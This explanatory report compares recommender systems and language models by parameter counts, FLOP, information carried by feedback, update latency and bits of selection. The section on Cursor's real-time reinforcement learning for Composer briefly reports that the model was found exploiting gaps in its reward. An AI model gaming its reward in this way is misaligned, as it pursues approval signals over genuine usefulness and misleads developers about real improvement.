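Khrylchenko and colleagues calculated the figure of 176 million for HSTU from the number and width of its layers. Zhai and colleagues describe that configuration as the largest they tested, so the model Meta deployed may have had a smaller network. Either way, the network accounts for around one parameter in 10,000.

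Yandex's model is the only one in the table with more dense parameters than embedding parameters. Yandex deployed a version with 126 million dense parameters because testing the billion-parameter version on live users would have cost too much.

### Why larger tables stopped helping

According to *MSN* (2026), engineers have usually enlarged recommenders by expanding either the tables or the network that combines their rows. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Meta's older kind of recommender stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while recommenders built on HSTU kept improving up to 1.5 trillion.

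A likely reason is that the older networks couldn't make much use of a larger table. Longer rows can hold more detail about each item, but the network has to compute how those details matter to this user at this moment. Khrylchenko and colleagues note that Google reported dense parts of only 1 million to 68 million parameters, in simplified versions of its production models. HSTU compares the events in a person's history with one another and with the candidate, which gives it more ways to use the stored information. Zhai and colleagues recommend lengthening the history and the rows together.

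Their results don't prove this explanation, because the HSTU models differed from the older ones in design and computation as well as in table size. Not every company ran into a limit at 200 billion parameters, either. Khrylchenko and colleagues cite Meta embedding tables with between 675 billion and 13 trillion parameters, so HSTU's 1.5 trillion wasn't a record. HSTU stood out for its computation, since Meta's new ranking model used 285 times as many FLOP as the one it replaced.

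Yandex's tests separate memory from computation more cleanly. Khrylchenko and colleagues kept the embedding table at 130 million parameters and enlarged the network from 3.2 million to 1.01 billion. Its predictions of engagement improved, with normalized entropy falling from 0.586 to 0.544.

They then gave a 126-million-parameter network a longer history as input. To measure the benefit, they added the network's output to Yandex's existing ranking model and checked how often that model put the better of two songs first. Accuracy rose by 2.32% with 2,048 past events and by 2.77% with 8,192, slightly more than the 2.66% gain from the billion-parameter network with 2,048. A longer history takes more computation but adds almost no parameters.

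Enlarging the network has limits too. Xu and colleagues increased Netflix's network from 2 million to 1 billion parameters while keeping the embedding size and training data the same. They measured quality by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right title comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. A curve fitted to the results for short-term viewing levelled off at 0.604, and the largest network was already close to that. Predictions of long-term taste still had room to improve, so adding parameters to the same network helped them more.

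### Active parameters and FLOP per prediction

Some language models also leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral, an early example, has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It needs enough memory for all 47 billion but does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 13 billion.

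The 31.75-billion-parameter language model has 23 expert layers. In each one, the router picks six of 128 experts, and a larger shared expert always runs. This leaves 3.31 billion active parameters, not counting the input table. At two FLOP per active parameter, processing one token takes about 6.6 billion FLOP, and training on it takes about 20 billion. Attention can add more compute, which depends on the length of the text and doesn't show up in the parameter count. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which describes another mixture-of-experts language model, gives a formula that adds four FLOP per token in each attention layer for every unit of width and every token of context.

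An idle expert resembles an unread embedding row, since both take up memory without adding computation, but experts are shared across many more training examples. If the router spreads its choices evenly, each expert processes almost 5% of all training tokens, or about 470 billion out of 10 trillion. The row for a video that only 200 people have watched is updated only by examples that involve those people. Adding a billion parameters to the experts gives a language model more general capacity, while adding a billion to the embedding table mostly gives a recommender room for more items or more detail about each one.

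Idle experts improve a model, and counting only active parameters would miss most of that gain. One version of OneRec-V2 has 4 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion are active, and reached a loss of 3.22. The loss was 3.33 for an ordinary 0.5-billion-parameter model with similar computation and 3.20 for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model.

FLOP per prediction varies enormously among recommenders. The retrieval model in *TransRetrieval* (2026) uses about 1.9 million FLOP per candidate, while Meta's Kunlun uses about 80,000 times as much for one ranking prediction.

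| Model | Parameters in use, without lookup tables | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *TransRetrieval* | undisclosed | 1.9 million per candidate |
| OneRec-V2 | 1 billion | 19 billion per example |
| TokenMixer-Large | 7.6 billion | 24 billion per training example |
| Kunlun | undisclosed | 155 billion per prediction |
| Adaptive Ranking Model | undisclosed | around 10 billion "per token" |
| Language model with 31.75 billion parameters | 3.3 billion | 6.6 billion per token, or 20 billion in training |

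OneRec-V2's figure probably also describes training, since six FLOP per parameter per token, multiplied by a billion parameters and three tokens, is 18 billion FLOP. If so, training OneRec-V2 on one example takes about as much computation as training the language model on one token.

Even the number of dense parameters is a poor guide to computation. Kuaishou compared several designs with a billion parameters each, and they needed between 19 billion and 635 billion FLOP per example. The design that needed the most ran the entire user history through the whole network, while OneRec-V2, which needed the least, ran only the three tokens it had to predict. Kuaishou lacked the computing resources to train the first design at that size. At 0.1 billion parameters, that design used 32 times as many FLOP as OneRec-V2 and reached a loss of 3.54, compared with 3.57 for OneRec-V2.

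In ByteDance's tests, a conventional network with 499 million dense parameters used 125 trillion FLOP per batch of 2,048 examples. TokenMixer-Large had 15 times as many parameters but used 49 trillion FLOP and made better predictions. It gives each group of facts about the user or item its own weights, so it uses each weight fewer times.

Researchers also seem to count FLOP differently. The formula in *RankMixer* (2025), which describes an earlier ByteDance design, gives two FLOP per dense parameter for one prediction, or 1.7 billion for a model with 850 million parameters. *HeMix* (2026) reports about 16 billion for a RankMixer model of that size, perhaps because its count includes other parts of the system or the compute used in training. It also reports that the HeMix model matched the RankMixer model's accuracy with 101 million parameters and 1.9 billion FLOP. This eightfold difference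 in FLOP is more reliable than any comparison between the two papers, because the same team counted FLOP for both models.

### Which counts can be compared

Total parameter counts are not comparable between recommenders and language models. HSTU has 47 times as many parameters in total as the language model in the table, but its largest reported encoder has about a nineteenth as many as the language model uses for one token. A recommender's embedding count indicates how much it can store about particular people and items, but a language model has no equivalent count.

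Dense parameter counts are roughly comparable if both developers leave out the lookup tables and state how many parameters are active. By that measure, deployed recommenders with published counts are the size of fairly small language models. GEM could be larger, since "billions" might mean 5 billion or 500 billion.

The FLOP count is the best of these measures for comparing computation, because an addition or multiplication is the same operation in both systems. But the two totals have to cover equivalent work, such as a year of training or one complete response. A single prediction is too small a unit, since a language model makes hundreds of predictions to write an answer and a recommender may score thousands of candidates to fill a feed.

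Recommenders can also share work between candidates. Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model processes a person's history once per request and reuses the result for every advertisement. Suppose the history takes 100 billion FLOP and each advertisement takes another 1 billion. Scoring one advertisement takes 101 billion FLOP, but scoring 100 takes 200 billion, or 2 billion each. Without any sharing, Kunlun would use about 3.3 trillion FLOP to score 21 advertisements, as much as the language model in the table uses for a 500-token answer, not counting the user's question.

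## How much feedback does each kind of system learn from, and how soon?

Recommenders get far more feedback from their users than language models do, and usually learn from it sooner. Ding and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Meta's largest advertising models train on tens of billions of examples a day. OneRec's 18 billion daily examples contain 54 billion tokens to predict, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*. At that rate, OneRec takes about nine months to train on 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

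In slides for a July 2024 talk, Zhai and colleagues wrote that recommender systems generate between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens every day. Even the lower figure is more than six times the Llama 3 total. But in their paper they describe tens of billions of user actions a day, which is thousands of times fewer. The difference probably comes from counting people's histories again for every prediction. Processing 10,000 past events for each of 10 billion predictions adds up to 100 trillion events, almost all of them repeats. So the figure in the slides is better evidence of how much data a recommender could process than of how much new feedback it receives.

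### How much of the feedback reaches training

Companies don't train on everything they log. Zhai and colleagues trained their test models on the equivalent of 100 billion examples, a few days' worth at tens of billions a day. Once OneRec has converged, Kuaishou drops the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scores the videos that OneRec generates, so those scores are predictions rather than records of what people did.

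Reinforcement learning in OneRec-V2 can use real reactions, but it is even more selective. It compares how long a user watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. If they watch a one-minute video for 40 seconds, at least as long as they watched 90% of the comparable ones, the video scores 0.9. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that the top quarter of each batch become positive examples and videos with an explicit "dislike" become negative ones. The rest, roughly three quarters of the data, don't affect this part of training, though they can still be used to train the model to predict videos.

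Language-model developers publish less about their data than they used to. The figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish token counts. Training compute limits how many tokens a model can process. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could process at most 170 trillion tokens. With 300 billion active parameters, the limit is 56 trillion. Actual pretraining totals are lower because reinforcement learning uses part of the compute.

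Preference training uses far fewer examples. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons of answers for Llama 2 in 2023. In reinforcement learning, the unit is an episode, which is one attempt at a task followed by a score. There is no published count of episodes for a frontier model, so we assume 100 million here.

### How much information a label carries

These counts are misleading because some events are much easier to predict than others. Information theory measures the difference in bits. If a model gave an outcome probability p and the outcome happened, the event carries −log₂ p bits, which is the same loss as before with a different base for the logarithm. For a yes-or-no label that comes out "yes" a fraction p of the time, the average is:

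H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose users click on 1% of advertisements. Each click then carries 6.64 bits, and each ignored advertisement carries 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.081 bits per label, so 30 billion labels carry about 2.4 billion bits, or 300 megabytes.

That calculation assumes a model that knows only the overall click rate, so it gives the most information a label could carry. A good recommender can already predict part of the outcome. In the tests by Zhai and colleagues, the best ranking model had a normalized entropy of 0.4845 for the main type of engagement. If 1% of the labels for that task were positive, each label would carry about 0.039 bits for this model (0.4845 × 0.081).

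Some of what remains is chance, which no model can learn. For example, each toss of a fair coin carries one bit of information, but seeing a million tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

Watch time carries more information than a click. If engineers divide watch times into four equally common ranges, each label carries up to two bits, 25 times as much as a click label at a 1% click rate. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes watch time as the densest feedback signal in short video, since every video someone sees produces a watch time.

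The identity of the video carries even more information, but much of it isn't about the user. OneRec-V2's billion-parameter model has an average loss of 3.27 nats for each of the three tokens that identify a video, or about 14 bits per video. Kuaishou's older recommender chose most of the videos in the training data, so many of those bits describe its choices. Kuaishou's engineers note that a model trained only to predict these videos can't outperform the older system. They fitted a curve to the losses of larger and larger models, and it levels off at 3.13 nats per token. This implies that even an enormous network trained on the same data would be unable to predict about 13.5 of the 14 bits.

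A language model with no knowledge would need 16.6 bits to pick one token from a list of 100,000. If a trained model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, each token carries three bits, and 15 trillion tokens carry 45 trillion bits.

A preference comparison or a pass/fail episode carries at most one bit. An episode carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% or 99% it carries 0.08, the same as the advertisement. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the model therefore provide little information, however long each attempt takes.

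| Label | Bits per label, at most | Number of labels | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, with a 1% base rate | 0.081 | 30 billion a day | 0.9 trillion a year |
| Watch time, in four equal ranges | 2 | 18 billion a day | 13 trillion a year |
| Text token, at a probability of one in eight | 3 | 15 trillion, once | 45 trillion |
| Human preference comparison | 1 | 1.4 million, once | 1.4 million |
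| Pass/fail episode, at a 50% pass rate | 1 | 100 million, once (assumed) | 100 million |

The advertising model gets 11 trillion click labels a year, compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens. At three bits per token, though, the text carries about 50 times as much information as the clicks. It carries only 3.4 times as much as the same number of watch times. If text carried one bit per token instead, a year of watch times and all of pretraining would carry about the same amount.

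The amount of computation per bit varies even more. Training the 31.75-billion-parameter language model from the previous section on one token takes about 20 billion FLOP, or 7 billion per bit at three bits a token. Training Meta's Kunlun on one click label takes about 465 billion FLOP, or nearly 6 trillion per bit. If the same language model writes 20,000 tokens to attempt a problem and then trains on them, it uses about 530 trillion FLOP to gain at most one bit.

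Developers still pay for reinforcement learning, so the value of feedback must depend on more than the number of bits it contains. At one bit each, all 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would fit in 175 kilobytes, but they show which whole answers people preferred. Pretraining has already taught the model to write many kinds of answer, and a fairly small amount of information may be enough to select among them.

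### Why more of the same feedback adds less

All of these totals overstate how much new information the systems receive, because some of the feedback is redundant. After 10,000 people have seen an advertisement with a 1% click rate, the platform can estimate that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. It needs another 990,000 views to narrow the margin to 0.01 points. Most of those views confirm the earlier estimate, unless the audience has changed in the meantime.

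Zhai and colleagues found that people's histories are also very repetitive. They randomly shortened histories of 4,096 events to 776 most of the time, which removed more than 80% of the tokens. Across settings that removed 64% to 84% of tokens, normalized entropy rose by no more than 0.002 on the main tasks. They describe the effect on quality as negligible. But by their own rule of thumb, an increase of 0.002 would lower Meta's main business metrics by about 1%, so the discarded events were mostly but not entirely redundant.

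A language model that has memorised a news article learns almost nothing from a second copy. Repeated attempts at the same problem in reinforcement learning can also teach a model little. OneRec's reinforcement learning adapts GRPO, a method from language models that generates a group of answers and compares each score with the group's average. If all 16 attempts at a problem pass, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

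Kuaishou also tested how much the source of feedback matters. Its engineers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of OneRec on essentially the same number of examples. The first learned only from reactions to videos that the older system had chosen, while the second also learned from reactions to OneRec's own choices. On Kuaishou's main app, the first version raised time spent by 0.165% over the original OneRec and lowered comments by 5%. The second raised time spent by 0.227% and comments by 6.4%. Reactions to a model's own choices are more useful because they cover the mistakes it currently makes.

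### From a user's action to a changed model

A system can collect a lot of feedback and still react slowly. In streaming training, the platform must log a user's action, join it to the right prediction, update the model, and publish the new weights before the action can affect other people's feeds. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explains how ByteDance built this loop. The system is now old, but few later papers describe the steps in as much detail.

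When the recommender shows an item, it logs the features, which are the facts it used to make the prediction. The user's actions go into a separate log. The two logs can arrive out of order, so a program called a joiner matches them using a key for each request.

A person may buy a product several days after seeing it, and the joiner can't keep every request in fast memory for that long. It moves older requests to disk and searches the disk if a late purchase doesn't match anything in memory. The delay also makes negative examples uncertain, since an advertisement that hasn't led to a purchase after an hour might still lead to one the next day.

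The joiner then writes training examples, but it keeps only some of the negatives (items the user ignored), which far outnumber the positives. This makes clicks too common in the training data. If the true click rate is 1% and the system keeps a tenth of the ignored items, clicks make up 9.2% of the examples. ByteDance corrects for this when the model makes predictions. In this example, it divides the predicted odds by ten, which turns 9.2% back into 1%.

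A training machine reads each new example once and updates a training copy of the model. Users get predictions from a separate serving copy, which is several terabytes and can't go offline while new weights arrive. The system therefore keeps a list of the embedding rows that have changed and sends only those. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes.

ByteDance sent the changed rows at least every few minutes, but the dense network only once a day, when traffic was lowest. The dense weights changed more slowly, and Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from leaving them slightly out of date. A video's row could therefore reflect this morning's reactions while the network that processed it dated from last night.

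### What a delay costs

Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks to measure the effect of delay. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the last two in order, updating the serving copy at different intervals. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. Random guessing would score 50%.

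| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating the model every five hours gained 0.24 percentage points over not updating it. Updating it every hour gained another 0.12, but updating it every half hour added only 0.02 more. Hourly updates captured nearly all of the measured benefit on this dataset. The test didn't include intervals of a few minutes, and the dataset, two days of advertising clicks, probably changes less than a feed of short videos does.

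The gain was far larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. That gain depends heavily on how old the batch-trained model was, which Liu and colleagues don't report, so the public dataset is better evidence for the effect of delay alone.

ByteDance also found that losing some feedback barely reduced its model's quality. It saved a full backup of the training copy only once a day, so a machine that failed could lose a day of updates. With 1,000 machines and a daily failure rate of 0.01% per machine, one fails every ten days on average. In a service with 15 million daily users, each failure loses one day of feedback from about 15,000 people.

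### Delays in current systems

A recommender that publishes a new model every ten minutes can take longer than that to learn from a user's action. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) measures the delay between an action and the moment when a model trained on it starts serving people. The median delay is 45 minutes, and 99% of actions get through within an hour. The system waits 15 minutes to group a person's actions into a session, then waits for the next release. Processing, queueing, training and uploading take up the rest.

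Meta and Kuaishou use streaming training for their large models, but the public figures cover only parts of the delay between users' behaviour and the models learning from it. Ding and colleagues report that restarts can add more than an hour for Meta's largest models. Users still get recommendations during a restart, but from increasingly outdated weights.

Every 1,000 training steps, Kuaishou sends OneRec's new parameters to the machines that generate video recommendations for reinforcement learning. OneRec-V2 also keeps training to predict which videos people will see, using the same loss as in pretraining. Its engineers say this captures changes in users' interests and keeps the model from moving too far from its pretrained version.

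Other companies still split training much as ByteDance did. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that trains the full model once a day and updates only the embedding tables in between. Its engineers freeze the dense weights between full training runs to keep the model's representation of each user stable.

Feedback takes longer to arrive when a model predicts long-term outcomes. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) studies models that predict how long a viewer will spend with a particular streamer over some future period. These models usually update once a day and stay fixed between updates, but the actual time isn't known until the period ends. If the period is seven days, a model updated tonight has no complete labels for anything it recommended in the past week.

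Recommender systems can therefore learn fastest from immediate reactions. A company can use a click within seconds, but it must wait a month to see whether a user has left the platform a month later. Even if it updates its model every ten minutes, it may know very little about whether this morning's recommendations were good for anyone in the long run.

### New inputs for old weights

A user's recent actions affect their feed much sooner as inputs to the model than through new weights. Sona keeps a profile of up to 1,000 events from each person's last 72 hours and writes new events to it directly. If someone watches three videos about baking bread, the next request can include all three. Less than an hour later, the model may also have new weights, which can affect everyone's feed, for example by changing what it recommends to other people who watched those videos.

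To save computation, some recommenders reuse a stored user embedding or list of recommendations instead of computing a new one for every request. Xu and colleagues simulated the effect at Netflix by testing predictions at increasing delays. On the task most sensitive to delay, mean reciprocal rank fell by 31% after 24 hours and by 41% after 48. One reason is that the person may already have watched the predicted title by the time the system uses the prediction. Predictions of long-term taste were less affected by delay.

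*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) compares the effects of outdated inputs and outdated weights in a search-advertising system. The system stores a summary of each person's advertising history and recalculates it whenever the person clicks on an advertisement. Using a six-month-old model removed 3.40 points of the improvement from these summaries, much more than using slightly outdated summaries did. But six months is a very long time for a production recommender to go without training, so we can't tell from this result whether a delay of a few hours matters more for the inputs or for the weights.

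### Language models that learn from live users

The coding company Cursor now updates some of its language models nearly as quickly as recommenders are updated. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions people accepted.

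They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best if it makes only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

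The training method needs reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, the old reactions no longer show how people would respond to the new version, so Cursor has to release it and collect new ones. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The main improvement was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

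The 400 million requests also provide more information than a typical set of paid preference labels. If only a tenth of them lead to a visible suggestion and programmers accept 30% of those, the 40 million accept-or-reject labels carry up to 35 million bits a day, 25 times as much as all the human comparisons for Llama 2. Many of these labels are probably redundant, because programmers often accept the same simple suggestions, such as closing brackets.

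Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of programming tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

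In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for such a large amount of data, but they could add up if Cursor obtained them several times a day. Jackson and colleagues also found the model exploiting gaps in its reward, which is a risk of any training on user approval.

Feedback on Composer's suggested edits usually arrives within an hour. Cursor expects that delay to grow as its models take on longer tasks and people check on them less often. Users would then respond to finished pieces of work, but less often. Recommenders face the same trade-off when they try to learn from long-term value instead of clicks.

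Cursor still relies on other kinds of training besides live feedback. It attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5, a 2026 successor, to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Moonshot had already done the pretraining.

| System | What the figure measures | Time |
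|---|---|---|
| Monolith, embedding tables | interval between releases | minutes |
| Monolith, dense network | interval between releases | 1 day |
| Sona | from a user's action to an updated model, median | 45 minutes |
| Cursor Tab | releasing a model and collecting data for the next step | 1.5–2 hours |
| Composer | one complete training cycle | about 5 hours |

Learning this quickly from live users still seems unusual for language models. In their 2025 post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labels and released a new model every few months. GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant, also learns from its users, but over a much longer cycle. For the model that suggests the next edit, GitHub uses language models to help filter out unclear examples, adds synthetic data from larger models, and publishes the result as a new release. GitHub's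 *The road to better completions* says that feedback from developers guides these improvements, and reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for one new version.

Other developers could copy Cursor's method without much difficulty. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that needed only a small change to an existing coding assistant. This version counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds. If the user is interrupted for that long, the model is trained as though they had rejected the suggestion.

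## How much selection happens each time a system responds?

Apart from any change to its weights, a system can improve a response by comparing alternatives and showing only the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a unit for this kind of selection. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one the system reached:

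bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

If a system picks the second-best of eight outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good as its pick, which is 2 bits of selection. Picking the best of 10,000 is 13.3 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one picked.

### What the number depends on

The amount of selection depends on the baseline, which is the set of outcomes we count as possible. Picking the best video from a catalogue of a billion amounts to about 30 bits of selection. But most of those videos are in a language the user doesn't speak or are years out of date. If we count only the 1,000 most popular videos of the day as possible, picking the best one amounts to about 10 bits.

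The choice of baseline matters even more for language models. At the earlier figures of 16.6 bits for a random token and three for a token of ordinary text, a random string of 500 tokens has about a one in 2⁶⁸⁰⁰ chance of looking like ordinary text, so writing readable sentences counts as 6,800 bits of selection. Measured against the same model's usual output, a first draft counts as zero bits, because the model didn't compare it with any alternatives.

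*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) deals with this by requiring a default probability for each outcome, meaning its probability without the optimizer. Two bits then means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing as well. One reader replied that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco, for example, can take much less optimization in Berkeley than in a desert.

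The number of bits also depends on what counts as one outcome, even when the system does the same work. In the earlier example of X's feed, choosing the best of 3,000 posts counts as 11.6 bits. If the outcome is instead the whole set of 35 posts, there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ possible sets, and choosing the best one counts as 271 bits.

The number of bits also depends on which ranking is used. X's weighted sum might put a post first out of 3,000 when the person reading it would have put it in the middle, so choosing that post counts as 11.6 bits by X's ranking and one bit by the reader's. The score may not measure anything real. If a system gave 10,000 videos random scores, choosing the top one would still count as 13.3 bits by those scores, but users would notice no improvement.

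A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The best of 10,000 nearly identical videos gets the same 13.3 bits as a video that is far better than the other 9,999. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes measuring how far each outcome is above the worst one, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push this measure arbitrarily close to zero.

Another approach, from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), is based on how a system responds to disturbance rather than on improbability. For Flint, a system optimizes more strongly if it keeps reaching its target despite more kinds of disturbance and larger ones. For example, a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through.

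Flint says that a network that identifies faces in photographs is not an optimizing system. A ranking model with fixed weights seems to belong in the same category, however many candidates it compares. The platform around it is different because if watch time falls when a popular creator leaves or users tire of a format, retraining and the engineers' experiments tend to push it back up. Bits of selection measure a single response, so they don't capture this recovery.

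### Distance from a reference model

Language model researchers usually measure selection as a distance from a reference model, the model before selection. For each response, they take the logarithm of its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the reference model. The average over the new system's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

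The simplest case is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a formula for how this changes a response's probability. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of everything the model might write, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 512, the best possible response becomes 512 times as likely, one at the 99th percentile becomes about three times as likely, and one at the 98th percentile becomes about one-sixtieth as likely.

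Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that win gives:

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 512, the divergence D is 6.24 − 1.00 = 5.24 nats, or 7.6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives 9 bits for the best of the same 512. The divergence is lower because the best of the 512 is usually near, but not at, the top of everything the model could write.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reward that favours 1. Best-of-n almost always returns 1, but this only doubles the probability of 1, so the divergence can never exceed one bit. The formula gives 7.6 bits for n = 512 and keeps growing with n.

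The formula fails there because nearly all the draws are repeats. It is exact if no two draws ever tie, and close if repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 512 and a δ of one in 100 million, that is about 0.005 nats. δ is easily that small for a long essay, but not for a yes-or-no answer.

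### Choosing among 512 videos

Kuaishou's OneRec generates 512 candidate videos for each request. Before settling on that number, its engineers tried others and recorded the P-score, their reward model's overall prediction of a user's preference. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives these results:

| Candidates | Bits, by rank | P-score | Predicted chance of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0.081 | 3.5% |
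| 64 | 6 | 0.205 | 5.7% |
| 512 | 9 | 0.338 | 8.1% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.386 | 8.9% |

Going from 8 to 512 candidates quadrupled the P-score. Kuaishou's engineers called the further gain from 1,024 marginal and chose 512 because of the cost. But the gain per doubling rose from about 0.041 between 8 and 64 candidates to 0.044 between 64 and 512, and 0.048 between 512 and 1,024.

These gains are in scores from Kuaishou's own reward model. Picking the highest-scoring video from a longer list raises the score even if users can't tell the difference, so results from live users are better evidence. In one set of live tests, the engineers compared versions of OneRec without reinforcement learning against the company's older recommender. People spent 0.10% less time in the app with 32 candidates, 1.11% more with 128, and 1.66% more with 512. They watched 4.2%, 12.8% and 15.5% fewer videos, respectively,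 so the average time per video rose in all three tests.

Reinforcement learning did some of this selection in advance, during training. It added 0.49 percentage points to time in the app with 32 candidates, but only 0.09 with 512. A model that has learned to generate good videos first gains less from a long list of alternatives. Counting candidates therefore leaves out any selection that happened in training.

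Another A/B test measured the effect of using a reward model to select among the videos OneRec generated. Without the reward model, time spent rose by only 0.01% on Kuaishou's main app and 0.06% on its Lite app. With it, time spent rose by the 0.54% and 1.24% mentioned earlier, and likes on the main app went from 2.0% below the older system to 2.4% above it. Nearly all of OneRec's published gain in time spent therefore depended on selection each time the system responded.

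OneRec uses beam search, which builds many identifiers in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. The formula that gives 7.6 bits for this selection assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply here. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou serves such models. In one setting, the system holds 512 partial identifiers, considers 8,192 ways to extend each of them, and keeps the 512 most likely of the resulting 4.2 million possibilities.

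Keeping one possibility in 8,192 amounts to 13 bits, but the system ranks possibilities here by the generating model's estimate of which video comes next, not by the reward model's score. The 512 finished candidates are all different, and the search discards unlikely videos before that stage. With no randomness in the search or the final choice, the system always picks the same video for a given input, so its divergence is −log₂ of that video's original probability. A video with a one-in-2,000 chance would give 11 bits, which is more than the formula's maximum.

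### Repeated sampling and long reasoning

Language models can also use extra computation to improve a response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing so. In parallel scaling, the model writes several answers and the system picks one. In serial scaling, the model writes a single, much longer answer, which lets it work through the problem.

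Most of the benefit of parallel scaling comes from the first few answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n answers scores higher than a single answer on the reward model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for four answers, 94% for 16 and 99.8% for 512. Going from 16 to 512 adds almost five bits of divergence but less than six percentage points to the win rate.

Those figures are for a reward model that always agrees with people's real preferences. Sriraman and Block study reward models that sometimes disagree, measuring the error by how often the model picks the wrong one of two typical answers. They prove that best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is then as good as any method that uses the same samples and scores. If n grows too large, the selected answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

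Sriraman and Block object to how an earlier analysis, which found best-of-n suboptimal, measured the reward model's error. It used the squared difference between predicted and true scores, which changes if every score is doubled, even though the same answer still wins. They also propose a version of best-of-n that penalizes answers the original model was very unlikely to write, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

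Some tasks come with a reliable way to check answers. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and further attempts add little. Selection can at most raise the chance of success from 10% to 100%, so the divergence can't exceed log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, however many attempts the model makes.

Serial scaling doesn't produce a list of finished answers to count or compare, but its results can be measured on the same scale. If long reasoning raises the success rate on that problem from 10% to 90%, it has the same effect as 22 attempts and is worth at least 2.5 bits. If the model would otherwise solve a problem once in a million attempts, reasoning that reliably finds the answer is worth 20 bits. According to Sriraman and Block, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length depends on drawing many samples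 in parallel. Much of the selection has therefore moved into training, as in OneRec.

| Outcome | Compared with | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 3,000 posts | the posts retrieved for that request | 11.6 |
| Best set of 35 posts out of 3,000 | every possible set of 35 | 271 |
| Best of a billion videos | the whole catalogue | 30 |
| Best of 512 independent draws | the model that generated them | 7.6 |
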